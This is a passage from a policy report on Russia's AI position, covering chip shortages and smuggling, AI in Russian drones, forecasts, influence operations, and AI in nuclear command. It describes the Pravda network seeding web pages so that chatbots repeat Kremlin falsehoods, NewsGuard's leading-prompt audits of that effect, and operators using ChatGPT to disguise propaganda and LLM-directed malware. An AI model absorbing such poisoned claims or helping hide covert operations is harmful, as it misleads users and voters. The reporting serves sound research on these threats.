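The bans also stopped Russia from having its own designs made abroad. Two Russian companies, MCST and Baikal Electronics, designed processors for servers and computers, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them. TSMC suspended deliveries, leaving more than 300,000 finished or half-finished Baikal processors in Taiwan. Moscow then looked into moving production to the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong. The Russia Program reports that they were unwilling because they feared the United States would punish them too.

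Russian chipmakers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030. Nvidia used that generation of manufacturing for its data-centre GPUs from about 2012 to 2015. In October 2026, a Russian government working group proposed allowing foreign GPUs in critical infrastructure and state systems, which CNews (2026) attributes to a lack of Russian GPUs. The technology committee of Russia's RISC-V Alliance, a chip-design industry group, sees little chance of catching up in GPUs for training large models, according to Vedomosti (2026).

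So Russia has to import the chips. The Wall Street Journal's analysis of UN trade data found that Russian imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84 percent lower in 2024 than before the war. The share from China and Hong Kong rose from 22 percent in 2021 to 92 percent in 2024. Together, the two figures suggest that recorded sales from China and Hong Kong fell by about a third rather than replacing Western supply, while everyone else's almost disappeared. If imports in 2021 stood at 100, China and Hong Kong supplied 22 that year and about 15 of the total of 16 in 2024.

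However, trade records miss goods that smugglers hide or mislabel, and they can miss sales through countries that nobody was watching. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100. If all the servers were full, the shipments contained almost 9,000 chips, with many times the capacity of Chervonenkis. Together, the chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month and one of 10^26 FLOP in about 11 months.

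The most important uncertainty about Russian compute is probably whether the buyers split the servers among many companies and ministries, because chips spread over dozens of buildings can't easily train one large model. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive, told the Wall Street Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale". Companies that use middlemen also pay more and can't count on repairs or a second delivery.

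The average cost of setting up a leading language model in Russia rose from 13.7 million roubles in the summer of 2025 to 38.8 million (about $460,000) a year later, CNews reported, citing calculations by analysts at the cloud company MWS Cloud. Newer models are often larger, so sanctions may explain only part of the increase. Most Russian customers interviewed for a CNews study between July and September 2026 wanted moderate systems for running models rather than the largest GPU clusters.

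### Kiselev's case against Russia

In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) argues that the chip shortage is a symptom of a political problem. He builds on the view of Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science, who said in St Petersburg in 2016 that Russia had often developed new technologies but failed to turn them into businesses because it lacked secure property rights, political competition and independent courts. Graham said Russians wanted the benefits of these institutions without the institutions themselves.

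Kiselev argues that new technology enriches new people and so threatens those who already hold power. Where courts can't protect a successful founder, the powerful can take the company, which discourages others from building one. He gives the example of Iran, where sanctions in the 2010s created room for local versions of Amazon and Uber, but members of the elite then seized them. Gateway House describes a similar case in Russia. Oleg Tinkov, the founder of what is now T-Bank, criticised the invasion and says he then had to sell his 35 percent stake with no chance to negotiate.

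Founders who left Russia have done better. Arkady Volozh, who co-founded Yandex, now runs Nebius from the Netherlands, which has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power. Nebius's second supercomputer, in Iceland, has a peak performance more than ten times that of Yandex's Chervonenkis. Kiselev says no Russian company could have won the Microsoft contract, partly because no global corporation would let Russian agencies access its data. He regards GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state.

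Funding and emigration figures support him. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. The Russian figure excludes what Sberbank spends from its own profits, which is probably far more. According to the To Vima article, officials in Moscow estimate that at least 100,000 IT workers emigrated in 2022 and did not return. Anna Fedosova, a former Russian technology worker who emigrated and now runs a startup in Prague, estimates that 70 to 80 percent of the most talented AI workers have left, though this is only her guess.

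China is a counterexample to Kiselev's claim that concentrated political power invariably leads to technological stagnation, since it also concentrates power and has the second-strongest AI industry in the world. His theory may explain why Russia has no equivalent of OpenAI, but it does not explain why Russia has no equivalent of DeepSeek. The supply of chips and the size of the home market seem to explain that better.

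He also uses "contender" to mean a country whose companies could lead the world and make money from it. For an agreement, the more important question is whether a government could exceed a limit on training, which takes one competent team and enough chips but no customers. The Soviet Union, for example, built nuclear weapons and rockets without secure property rights.

### Talent, energy and help from China

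Russia still produces strong mathematicians and engineers, and its government is trying to steer more of them into AI. *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes a new presidential commission, changes to school curricula and an AI faculty at Moscow State University, due to admit its first 72 students in September 2026. Vladimir Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova, who heads the university's AI institute, told a conference that "talent is everything". Seventy-two students a year will not replace the people who left, but a frontier model doesn't need thousands of researchers. Ostrovsky considers hardware the greater weakness, and Gref and Krainov evidently agree.

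Putin emphasises energy. At a press conference in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, after a meeting with Trump and Xi, he said that Russia had a "global" advantage in AI. Sputnik (2026) quotes him on companies that lead at home and work abroad, and then on Russia's civil nuclear industry, hydrocarbons and hydroelectric power. He said these made Russia a good partner for countries that want to develop AI. Sputnik is state media, so its report is good evidence of what he said but weak evidence that Russia has such an advantage.

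Energy is an advantage for a country that already has chips, but Russia has too few chips for electricity to be the main obstacle. A training run of 10^26 FLOP over three months takes about 32,000 H100s, which would draw around 45 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. Russian data centres had connections for about 2,600 megawatts in April 2024. Well-located sites with power connections are scarcer, though, and Russian banks have complained that finding land for a 60-megawatt centre near Moscow or St Petersburg can take up to three years.

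Putin's argument is stronger if a foreign partner supplies the chips. A Chinese company could install its own hardware next to a Siberian dam and pay Russia for the power. But it would risk American sanctions and have to divert chips from the Chinese market, which is also short of them.

China could help Russia more than any other country could, but so far it has mostly helped in ways that require little sacrifice. Chinese open-weight models, for example, are available to everyone. At the start of 2025, Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI research. Moscow State University and a Chinese partner have a joint university in Shenzhen with a computing cluster that would rank sixth in Russia if it were there, though that ranking reflects Russia's shortage of computing power as much as the cluster's size. CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026) describes Russian companies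 as severely short of chips and looking to Chinese alternatives to Nvidia. But Chinese companies, at least, have put their access to Western markets ahead of the partnership, as Chinese factories did when they refused to make Russian processors.

On balance, Kiselev is right that Russia is not competing for the lead. Kirill Chernovol of Moscow's Gaidar Institute suggests a more realistic ambition, a place among the secondary AI powers behind an American and Chinese duopoly.

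### AI in Russian weapons

Military AI needs far less compute than frontier training. Suppose an arms manufacturer trains a small program to recognise vehicles, using 500 passes through a set of 100,000 labelled pictures. Running the program on one picture takes about 3 × 10^10 operations, and training on it takes about three times as many, so the whole training run takes around 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could do this in about three hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP is more than 20 million times larger, so no plausible limit on frontier training would affect the vehicle detector.

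Running the detector also takes little compute, about 10^12 operations a second to process 30 pictures a second. Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a module smaller than a credit card that the company sells for robots and cameras, can do up to 10^14. Smugglers can carry many of these modules in a suitcase, whereas an eight-GPU server weighs more than 100 kilograms.

Drone makers use this computing power for several tasks. Software can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, so jamming satellite signals no longer sends the drone off course. It can also keep following a target that an operator has picked, even if jamming cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres. A drone counts as an autonomous weapon if it searches an area and picks its own target. Neither of these tasks makes it one, because a person still chooses what it attacks.

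The Lancet, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, is the longest-serving Russian example. Recovered Lancets contained an older Nvidia module, the Jetson TX2. Russian videos from 2023 showed a "target locked" message on the operator's screen, but the software could produce that message just by following a marked object, so the videos don't prove that it recognised a tank as a tank.

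The strongest evidence of a Russian autonomous weapon concerns the V2U drone. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that Russia was using it in the Sumy region and that it could search for and select targets by itself. Its computer was a Chinese-made unit with a Jetson Orin module. The agency found only one satellite-navigation module and concluded that the drone probably navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored images.

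Russia's long-range attack drone, the Geran-2, is a version of the Iranian Shahed. Russia launched more than 5,000 long-range drones and decoys in some months of 2025. Most fly to coordinates entered before launch, which takes no AI. That year, Ukrainian officers described a captured variant with a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer.

| System | What it does without an operator | Computing hardware | Status |
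|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Follows a target that a person has chosen | Nvidia Jetson TX2 | In use; hardware well documented, target recognition less so |
| V2U | Navigates by camera; reportedly finds and selects targets | Nvidia Jetson Orin in a Chinese-made computer | In use in 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
| Ordinary Geran-2 | Flies to preset coordinates | Conventional navigation electronics | In use by the thousand |
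| Geran variant with camera | Reportedly recognises targets | Nvidia Jetson Orin | Recovered in 2025; numbers unknown |
| Svod command system | Intended to combine battlefield reports into one picture for commanders | Unknown | Announced, with trials in 2025; results unknown |
| Drone swarms | Intended to coordinate an attack among themselves | Unknown | Close to use, according to Miller |

The historian Chris Miller writes in *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent* that drone swarms were only an aspiration at the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and are now close to becoming real. He also says that Russia has smuggled in thousands of chips for AI-enabled drones, some of them high-end GPUs.

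Command systems are harder to judge than drones because they leave no wreckage for the other side to examine. Defence ministry announcements about the Svod command system describe what it should do, but they are weak evidence that it speeds up decisions at the front. They are also weak evidence that much of it is AI, since ordinary software can put many reports on one map.

Even for drones, the evidence is better on hardware than on behaviour. An engineer who opens a wreck can identify the chip but may not be able to tell whether software or a person chose the target, particularly if the explosion destroyed the memory. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which wants tighter controls on chips and so has a reason to stress what Russian drones can do with them. Russian manufacturers also have a reason to exaggerate. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many drones carry these modules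 or how often they attack without a human decision.

The drones Russia relies on most may not need AI. Since 2024 it has used many small drones that an operator steers through a thin fibre-optic cable, which unrolls behind the drone and is immune to radio jamming. This makes autonomy less urgent, although the cable limits the drone's range and each drone still needs an operator.

Putin considers domestic AI the only way to escape Western technological dominance, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. But Russia's most advanced known drones depend on an American chip, often in a Chinese-made computer. That might change if Russia can make specialised chips for running models in industry and robotics, which the RISC-V Alliance's review describes as a better prospect. In these fields, much as in drones, low power consumption and quick responses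 matter more than raw speed.

### One, three and five years from now

Any forecast depends mainly on how many chips Russia can gather in one place. The estimates here start from 10,000 H100-class chips, roughly what the Indian servers could have supplied. The estimates also assume that sanctions continue and that Russia does not steal a finished frontier model.

Within a year, Russia could use those chips to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take around 290 days and leave no computing power for the experiments that Gref considers decisive, so it is just about possible but unlikely. Russian companies will more likely keep adapting Chinese models and stay some months behind them. The army could field many more drones like the V2U, since it already has the design and the modules are easy to buy.

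The range of outcomes over three years is much wider. If Russia's stock doubled each year, it would reach 80,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 36 days. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, the extra 70,000 would cost around $2.2 billion before smugglers' fees, which the Russian state could afford. Getting that many chips past export controls would be harder, unless Chinese manufacturers chose to sell to Russia. Even then, Russia would have less than a tenth of the compute planned for Colossus 2 alone.

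If Russia's chip stock stayed at 10,000, it would fall further behind while the leaders kept advancing, but it could still catch up if they stopped. With 1/140 of Colossus 2's planned compute, and better algorithms multiplying its effective compute by three to six each year, Russia would need 2.8 to 4.5 years to catch up, according to the catch-up formula.

If Russia's planned 28-nanometre production stays on schedule, it should begin within five years. It would not give Russia competitive training chips, but it might be enough for drones. In 2016 the Chinese company DJI used a 28-nanometre vision chip, the Movidius Myriad 2, in its Phantom 4, a consumer drone that could avoid obstacles and follow a person. With its own 28-nanometre chips, Russia could make military drones that no foreign chip embargo can stop, while still importing every chip it uses to train large models.

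| Time from now | If chips arrive only in small lots | If China sells AI chips freely | Military AI in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Adapted Chinese models and some original ones; runs of about 10^25 FLOP | Little difference, because new clusters and software take time | More drones that follow or select targets, using imported modules |
| Three years | Further behind, unless the leaders stop | Runs of 10^26 FLOP in weeks | Coordinated groups of drones plausible |
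| Five years | No competitive training chips of its own | A secondary AI power that depends on Chinese supply | Domestic drone chips possible |

The column on free Chinese chip sales is the least certain. China has so far kept most of its chips, but it may have more to spare as its production grows. The Chinese government could then affect Russia's breakout time more than anyone in Moscow could.

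## Russia's use of technology for political ends

Russian agencies and their contractors can use AI against other countries without a strong domestic AI industry, because they can rent an American model or download a Chinese one. They have tried to sway foreign elections online since at least 2016, and more recently they have used AI to do it. Some people therefore count Russia as a significant AI actor despite its weak AI companies.

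An influence operation is a covert attempt to sway opinion or politics, usually in another country. Researchers can measure its output (how much the operators publish), its reach (how many real people see it) and its effect (how many people change their opinion or vote). Output is by far the easiest to measure, so most reports are about that, but an operation can publish a great deal and have almost no readers.

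### The 2016 operation

Before the US presidential election of 2016, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company financed by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, posed as Americans on social media. Facebook later estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen their posts. Separately, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, stole emails from the Democratic Party and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman and had them published. The US special counsel, Robert Mueller, indicted 13 Russians over the social media operation and 12 GRU officers over the hacking. The Agency had to pay people who knew English and followed American politics to write its posts, but language models have since made such work much cheaper.

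### Cloned news sites and machine-written articles

Two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, run an operation known as Doppelgänger. They copy the look of a real newspaper's website, register a similar address and fill the copy with invented articles. The US Justice Department says they act at the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. The United States and the EU have sanctioned both companies.

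The operation was active again four weeks before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by the American threat-intelligence company Alethea, describes more than 50 accounts on X that posed as Israelis and French voters and posted once each between 7 and 9 October. More than 1,000 other accounts then quoted those posts an estimated 150,000 times, without adding text, underneath popular posts on unrelated subjects. Many of the posts linked through a chain of hidden redirects to copies of Israel's *Walla!* and France's *Le Parisien* and *Le Point*. The message for American and Israeli readers was that Democrats had turned against Israel.

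The operators had registered the three copies 17 months earlier and kept them in reserve, so they plan well ahead. But real users hardly reacted to the posts. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future had seen much the same in 2023, when posts linking to Doppelgänger articles got a handful of views each at most, according to CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience*. The operation also needs little AI, because ordinary software can copy a website and run a thousand accounts. One of its images, of a Democratic donkey tearing an Israeli flag, was AI-generated.

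AI makes more difference to written articles. DCWeekly posed as an American news site until the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian propaganda network. Its operators mostly copied articles from right-leaning outlets until 20 September 2023, then generally used AI to rewrite articles, which let them draw on more sources and adjust the tone.

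*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared 22,889 articles from before and after the site's switch to AI. All were published before the site was exposed, so the operators were not yet reacting to bad publicity. Output about doubled after the switch, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones. This is good evidence that AI made propaganda easier to produce, although it comes from a single site, and the operators may have changed other things at the same time. The study doesn't show that AI made the propaganda more convincing or that people read the extra articles.

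### Faked video in the elections of 2026

The group that researchers call Storm-1516 specialises in staged videos. It films actors and often uses AI to swap their faces for other people's. In October 2026, Darren Linvill of Clemson University and several research groups attributed to it two such videos that made a baseless accusation against the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas.

NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that a month-old account with few followers posted the videos on X, and 15 automated accounts shared them at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. One of the three had advertised for paid partnerships, and Linvill says Russian operators increasingly pay influencers. Other accounts then shared the posts in replies to politicians and journalists. One video had about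 857,000 views within 24 hours. By the next evening, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones.

The evidence on who runs Storm-1516 is fairly strong. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) notes that Microsoft calls it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that the group has links to the GRU and that its members include former employees of Prigozhin's "troll factory". In December 2025, the German government publicly blamed Russia for the group's work and summoned the Russian ambassador.

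Storm-1516 has also targeted other countries. DFRLab examined 45 of its campaigns against Armenia since spring 2025, which spread invented stories on subjects ranging from assassinations to marriage scandals. *Hungary for more?* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) describes fabricated news outlets and influencers, who were probably paid, attacking the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, before Hungary's April 2026 election.

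A second network, Matryoshka, puts the logos of real news organisations on its fakes. In September and October 2026 it spread AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher seemed to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats. In *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026), the London research institute ISD counted 269 Matryoshka posts in 21 days before German state and municipal elections and noted recycled stories and basic production errors. Matryoshka's content supports the Kremlin, but nobody has publicly identified its operators, according to Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, which followed the network into the Swedish elections.

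Matryoshka also shows that view counts can be a poor measure of reach. Its posts can gain up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then none, with almost no likes or reposts. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports Bloomberg's conclusion that fake engagement inflates the numbers. Some of the Texas video's 857,000 views may also be fake, though accounts with large followings did share it.

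American officials agree that Russia was behind much of this activity. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said a classified report described Russia using AI to spread disinformation about candidates. They had to describe it themselves because the administration had decided not to issue public warnings, according to Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*. In 2024, the intelligence agencies had sometimes issued more than one such warning a week. Himes also said there was no sign of Russia interfering with the voting itself.

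### Chatbots as tools and as targets

OpenAI blocks access to ChatGPT from Russia, so Russian operators use virtual private networks to disguise their location. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", supposedly an expert community in Israel. The institute published an index of national sovereignty that presented Russia favorably. Its website listed famous scholars, but 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts and asked it to remove any signs that they were Russian. Most posts got few views, although the related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

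Another group ran the "Social Research Center" in Latin America, where it hired local researchers who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. It mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI, which calls this operation "Dark Clark", did not firmly attribute it but saw possible links to a successor of Prigozhin's organisation. The operators used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for fake recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

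OpenAI rated Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation spreads, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI had never disrupted an operation at that level before, and had rated the Burke Institute at the low end of Category Three. But Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, so AI probably contributed little to the operation's success. The operators' own claims of success are weak evidence, because people tend to exaggerate when they report to a superior.

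Propaganda can also target chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. France's agency against foreign disinformation, VIGINUM, traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites have few human visitors, and many researchers suspect that they are intended mainly for software. Chatbots are trained on web pages and often search the web before answering, so a claim that appears on hundreds of pages is more likely to turn up in their answers.

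NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how often ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports a rate of 33 percent. NewsGuard put 15 false claims to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody who wanted to spread it. According to Lawfare, NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, found a rate of 31.75 percent for claims from Storm-1516.

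Academic researchers have found much lower rates. In 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots questions about Russian disinformation. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated false claims, and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. These references mostly appeared in answers to obscure questions that few reputable outlets had covered. The researchers attributed them to a shortage of good sources and found little evidence that Russia had successfully manipulated the models.

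Much of the gap between the two sets of results probably comes from differences in the questions. Two of NewsGuard's three versions of each question push the chatbot towards the false claim. This is a fair test of how easily somebody can misuse the chatbot, but it overstates what an ordinary user would see. Companies have also since replaced the models used in both sets of tests. Neither set measured how often people ask such questions, so the reach of the Pravda network through chatbots remains unknown.

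### Language models in hacking

Microsoft and OpenAI announced in February 2024 that they had closed accounts belonging to the GRU hackers known as APT28 or Forest Blizzard. The hackers had used language models to research satellite communications and radar and to get help with simple programming, which an ordinary engineer might also have done.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that hackers had sent Ukrainian officials emails carrying a program it called LAMEHUG. The program contained plain-language descriptions of tasks, which it sent over the internet to a language model, and it ran the commands the model returned. Most malicious programs have their commands already written into them. LAMEHUG's commands gathered information about the infected computer and copied documents from it. CERT-UA attributed the program to APT28 with moderate confidence.

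In this attack on Ukraine, the Russian hackers' program used Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the American company Hugging Face. Any competent programmer could have written the commands, so the model added little beyond making the program somewhat harder for security software to recognise. Much stronger models have appeared since, and this case is weak evidence of what hackers could do with them.

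| Operation | Who ran it | Who attributed it | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, 2016 | A company financed by Prigozhin | US special counsel | Human writers produced the posts |
| Doppelgänger | Social Design Agency and Structura | US Justice Department | Made some images |
| DCWeekly | A Russian propaganda network | BBC and Clemson University | Rewrote articles |
| Storm-1516 | Reportedly former "troll factory" staff with GRU links | Microsoft, German government, Clemson University | Swapped actors' faces |
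| Matryoshka | Unknown | Independent researchers, as pro-Kremlin | Faked celebrities |
| Pravda network | TigerWeb | VIGINUM | Chatbots are the suspected target |
| Dark Clark | Possibly a successor to Prigozhin's organisation | OpenAI, without firm attribution | Wrote internal reports, forged documents and scripts |
| LAMEHUG | APT28, with moderate confidence | CERT-UA | Wrote commands for infected computers |

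### Whether the operations changed anyone's mind

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful study of whether Russia's 2016 campaign changed people's views. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds. This let them check whether views changed more among people who had more Russian posts in their feeds.

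An estimated 32 million Americans on Twitter had at least one Russian post in their feeds in the eight months before the 2016 election. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Donald Trump already, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month before the election, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

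People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not change their positions on eight policy issues measurably more than other people did, and they did not see the two candidates as further apart. The best estimate for the vote was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 percent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

Even the top of that range, 0.78 points among Twitter users, would probably not have decided the election. About 21 percent of American adults used Twitter, so the effect among all adults would be about 0.16 points. If all those voters had switched from Clinton to Trump, the margin would have moved by about 0.33 points. Clinton lost Michigan by less than that, but she lost Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by more than 0.7 points each, and she needed all three states. The calculation assumes that Twitter users in those states reacted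 like those elsewhere.

Eady and colleagues studied only Twitter, and they say they can't rule out effects through other platforms or hacking. The stolen emails may have mattered more than the posts, because American newspapers and television reported on them for weeks. The study is also observational, so it can't prove that the posts had no effect on anyone.

No comparable study exists for the AI-assisted operations, and the evidence on their reach is mixed. DFRLab's *Foreign and domestic* (2026) reports that a Russian operation in Moldova gained substantial exposure across TikTok, X, Facebook and Telegram despite the authorities' attempts to limit it. The pro-European governing party still kept its majority in September 2025. Open Measures' *After the Vote* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the American midterms and outperformed the polls, although most of the known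 Russian fakes were aimed at them. These results can't show whether the fakes affected the votes, since nobody knows how the votes would have gone without them.

US intelligence agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 election, though they considered Russia's influence efforts the most significant. American officials usually distinguish interference, which means tampering with the voting, from influence, which means trying to sway voters. The agencies' finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that foreign influence efforts failed to change anyone's mind.

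People also see Russian operations where there may be none. After Ukrainian drones struck Yandex's data centres, viral posts claimed that Russian-run accounts in far-right and populist communities in Germany, the United States and Britain had gone silent. In *Same Schmitz, Different Day*, the research company Graphika reports finding no notable change in those communities. Overestimating Russia's influence helps the operators, because one of their aims is to make voters distrust elections.

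### From misuse to a seat in the talks

Whatever effect Russia's operations had on voters, they show that a state can do harm with AI models it did not build. This is a good reason for rules on misuse. Companies could watch for covert operations and share what they find, and governments could require them to do so. OpenAI already bans accounts used in such operations and passes information to the authorities. Bessent's protocol on non-state actors would not obviously help, because the GRU is part of the Russian state.

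Account bans also have no effect on a model that the operators have downloaded. Qwen 2.5-Coder has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and needs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. Rewriting a news article might involve 3,000 tokens, or about 2 × 10^14 operations. Rewriting the 22,889 articles that Wack and colleagues studied would take about 4.4 × 10^18. One Nvidia H100 could do that in about three hours at the speed it reaches in training, or in perhaps a day under worse conditions, so sanctions on chips can't prevent work on this scale.

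For the same reason, Russia's record of political operations is almost no evidence of whether it has to join a limit on frontier training. The operators of DCWeekly doubled their output with 2023 models, and swapping actors' faces doesn't require a frontier model either, so a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would not affect any of these operations. Whether Russia could break such a ban depends on its chips and on whether it could steal a model, not on its skill at propaganda. At most, Russian operators could weaken support for an agreement, for example by forging documents that show one party cheating.

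Other states also misuse AI. The OpenAI report that covers Dark Clark also describes an Iranian operation that placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. China tried to influence particular races in 2024, according to the US intelligence review, and American officials say that cheap AI tools have drawn groups such as Hezbollah into such activity. China has a seat in the talks because of its models and chips, and if misuse were enough to earn one, Iran would have a claim as well as Russia.

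Russia's record suggests that an agreement on misuse should bind it, since a rule that left out one of the most active offenders would miss much of the problem. A promise would also give other states an agreed standard to hold Russia to. But the record also gives reason to doubt that Russia would comply. Under Barrett's theory, Russia would keep the promise only if that served it better than breaking it. The operations are cheap, and penalties so far have not stopped them. Doppelgänger, for example, continued after sanctions and the seizure of its web addresses.

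The other conclusion is that Russia's signature on a treaty would be worth little. Its operators work through contractors, front organisations and disguised connections so that the government can deny responsibility, and they could continue to do so after it signed. Sceptics can also cite Russia's arms control record, though that has to be judged treaty by treaty.

The United States and Russia have negotiated over such issues before. In 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on channels for dealing with computer security incidents, including a direct telephone line between the White House and the Kremlin. The agreement did not prevent Russia's hacking in 2016, but that October the Obama administration used one of the channels to warn Russia against interfering with the U.S. election.

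The sceptics have the better case on influence operations, because other states can't easily verify a promise to stop them, and the measures that have worked best did not need Russia's consent. OpenAI closed the accounts, X suspended some of the networks and researchers exposed the fake sites. The United States and China could require their own companies to do more of this without involving Russia. A channel for discussing incidents with Russia is still worthwhile, because it takes few resources and is useful even between governments that don't trust each other.

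## AI in nuclear command and the three-way summit of November 2026

Russia's participation matters more to an agreement on AI in nuclear command than to any other AI agreement, because nobody outside Russia can decide how it controls its nuclear weapons. American companies, by contrast, can close the accounts of Russian propagandists without asking Moscow. Russia could also break a nuclear command agreement without a frontier model or many chips, because one small program in the wrong part of a command system would be enough.

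### Where AI could enter

Nuclear command involves detecting an attack, combining reports from different sensors, advising the leader and sending the launch order. Software already helps with much of this. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses "AI" in this context to mean systems trained on large datasets rather than older programs that follow fixed rules.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile launched from a submarine near the coast may arrive in less than 15. A leader who wants to launch before incoming warheads destroy the country's own missiles has only part of that time to decide.

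Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported five American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. A modern image classifier might have recognised the reflection, but if it had made the same mistake, it would not have checked the result against the likely size of a real attack, as Petrov did.

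Even a very accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose it examines 1,000 flashes and rocket launches a year and wrongly labels one in 100,000 as an attack. It would then raise one false alarm a century on average. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, ten out of eleven alarms will be false.

Engineers would also struggle to show that the error rate was that low. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. For a rate of one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 trials without an error, or 300 years of real events. They would have to rely on simulations, and RSIS warns that a system that does well in simulations may still fail in operation.

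Militaries guard against faulty sensors by comparing satellite data with radar. If each is wrong once in 1,000 times and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in a million. Using one AI system to interpret both could remove this protection, because a single flaw might produce the same mistake in each. If radar is also wrong in a tenth of the cases where the satellite is wrong, the joint error rate rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. An enemy could cause such a flaw by tampering with the training data. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports warnings from former military officials and other experts that corrupted data could lead to hasty launch decisions.

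AI could also list and rank a leader's options. RSIS points out that a model's advice can look more objective than a person's, so officers under pressure may rely on it too much. But faster staff work could give a leader more time to think, if the government uses the time saved to wait for better evidence rather than planning to respond sooner.

The most dangerous use would be software that sends a launch order by itself, since nobody could then stop a mistake.

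### The three arsenals

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated the number of warheads in January 2025 as follows.

| Country | Warheads for military use | Of these, on missiles or at bomber bases | Retired, awaiting dismantlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 1,718 | 1,150 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 1,477 |
| China | 600 | 24 | 0 |

Russia had about 45 percent of the world's 9,614 warheads for military use. The United States and China together had 4,300, almost exactly as many as Russia. The Pentagon expects China's growing arsenal to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030.

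The number of warheads is only a rough guide to the risk of an accident, which depends more on how good a country's warning systems are and how quickly it plans to launch. Launch speed also makes Russia important, because it and the United States both keep hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes. Russia also passes every part of the test for whether an agreement needs a particular state.

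### Perimeter and the "Dead Hand"

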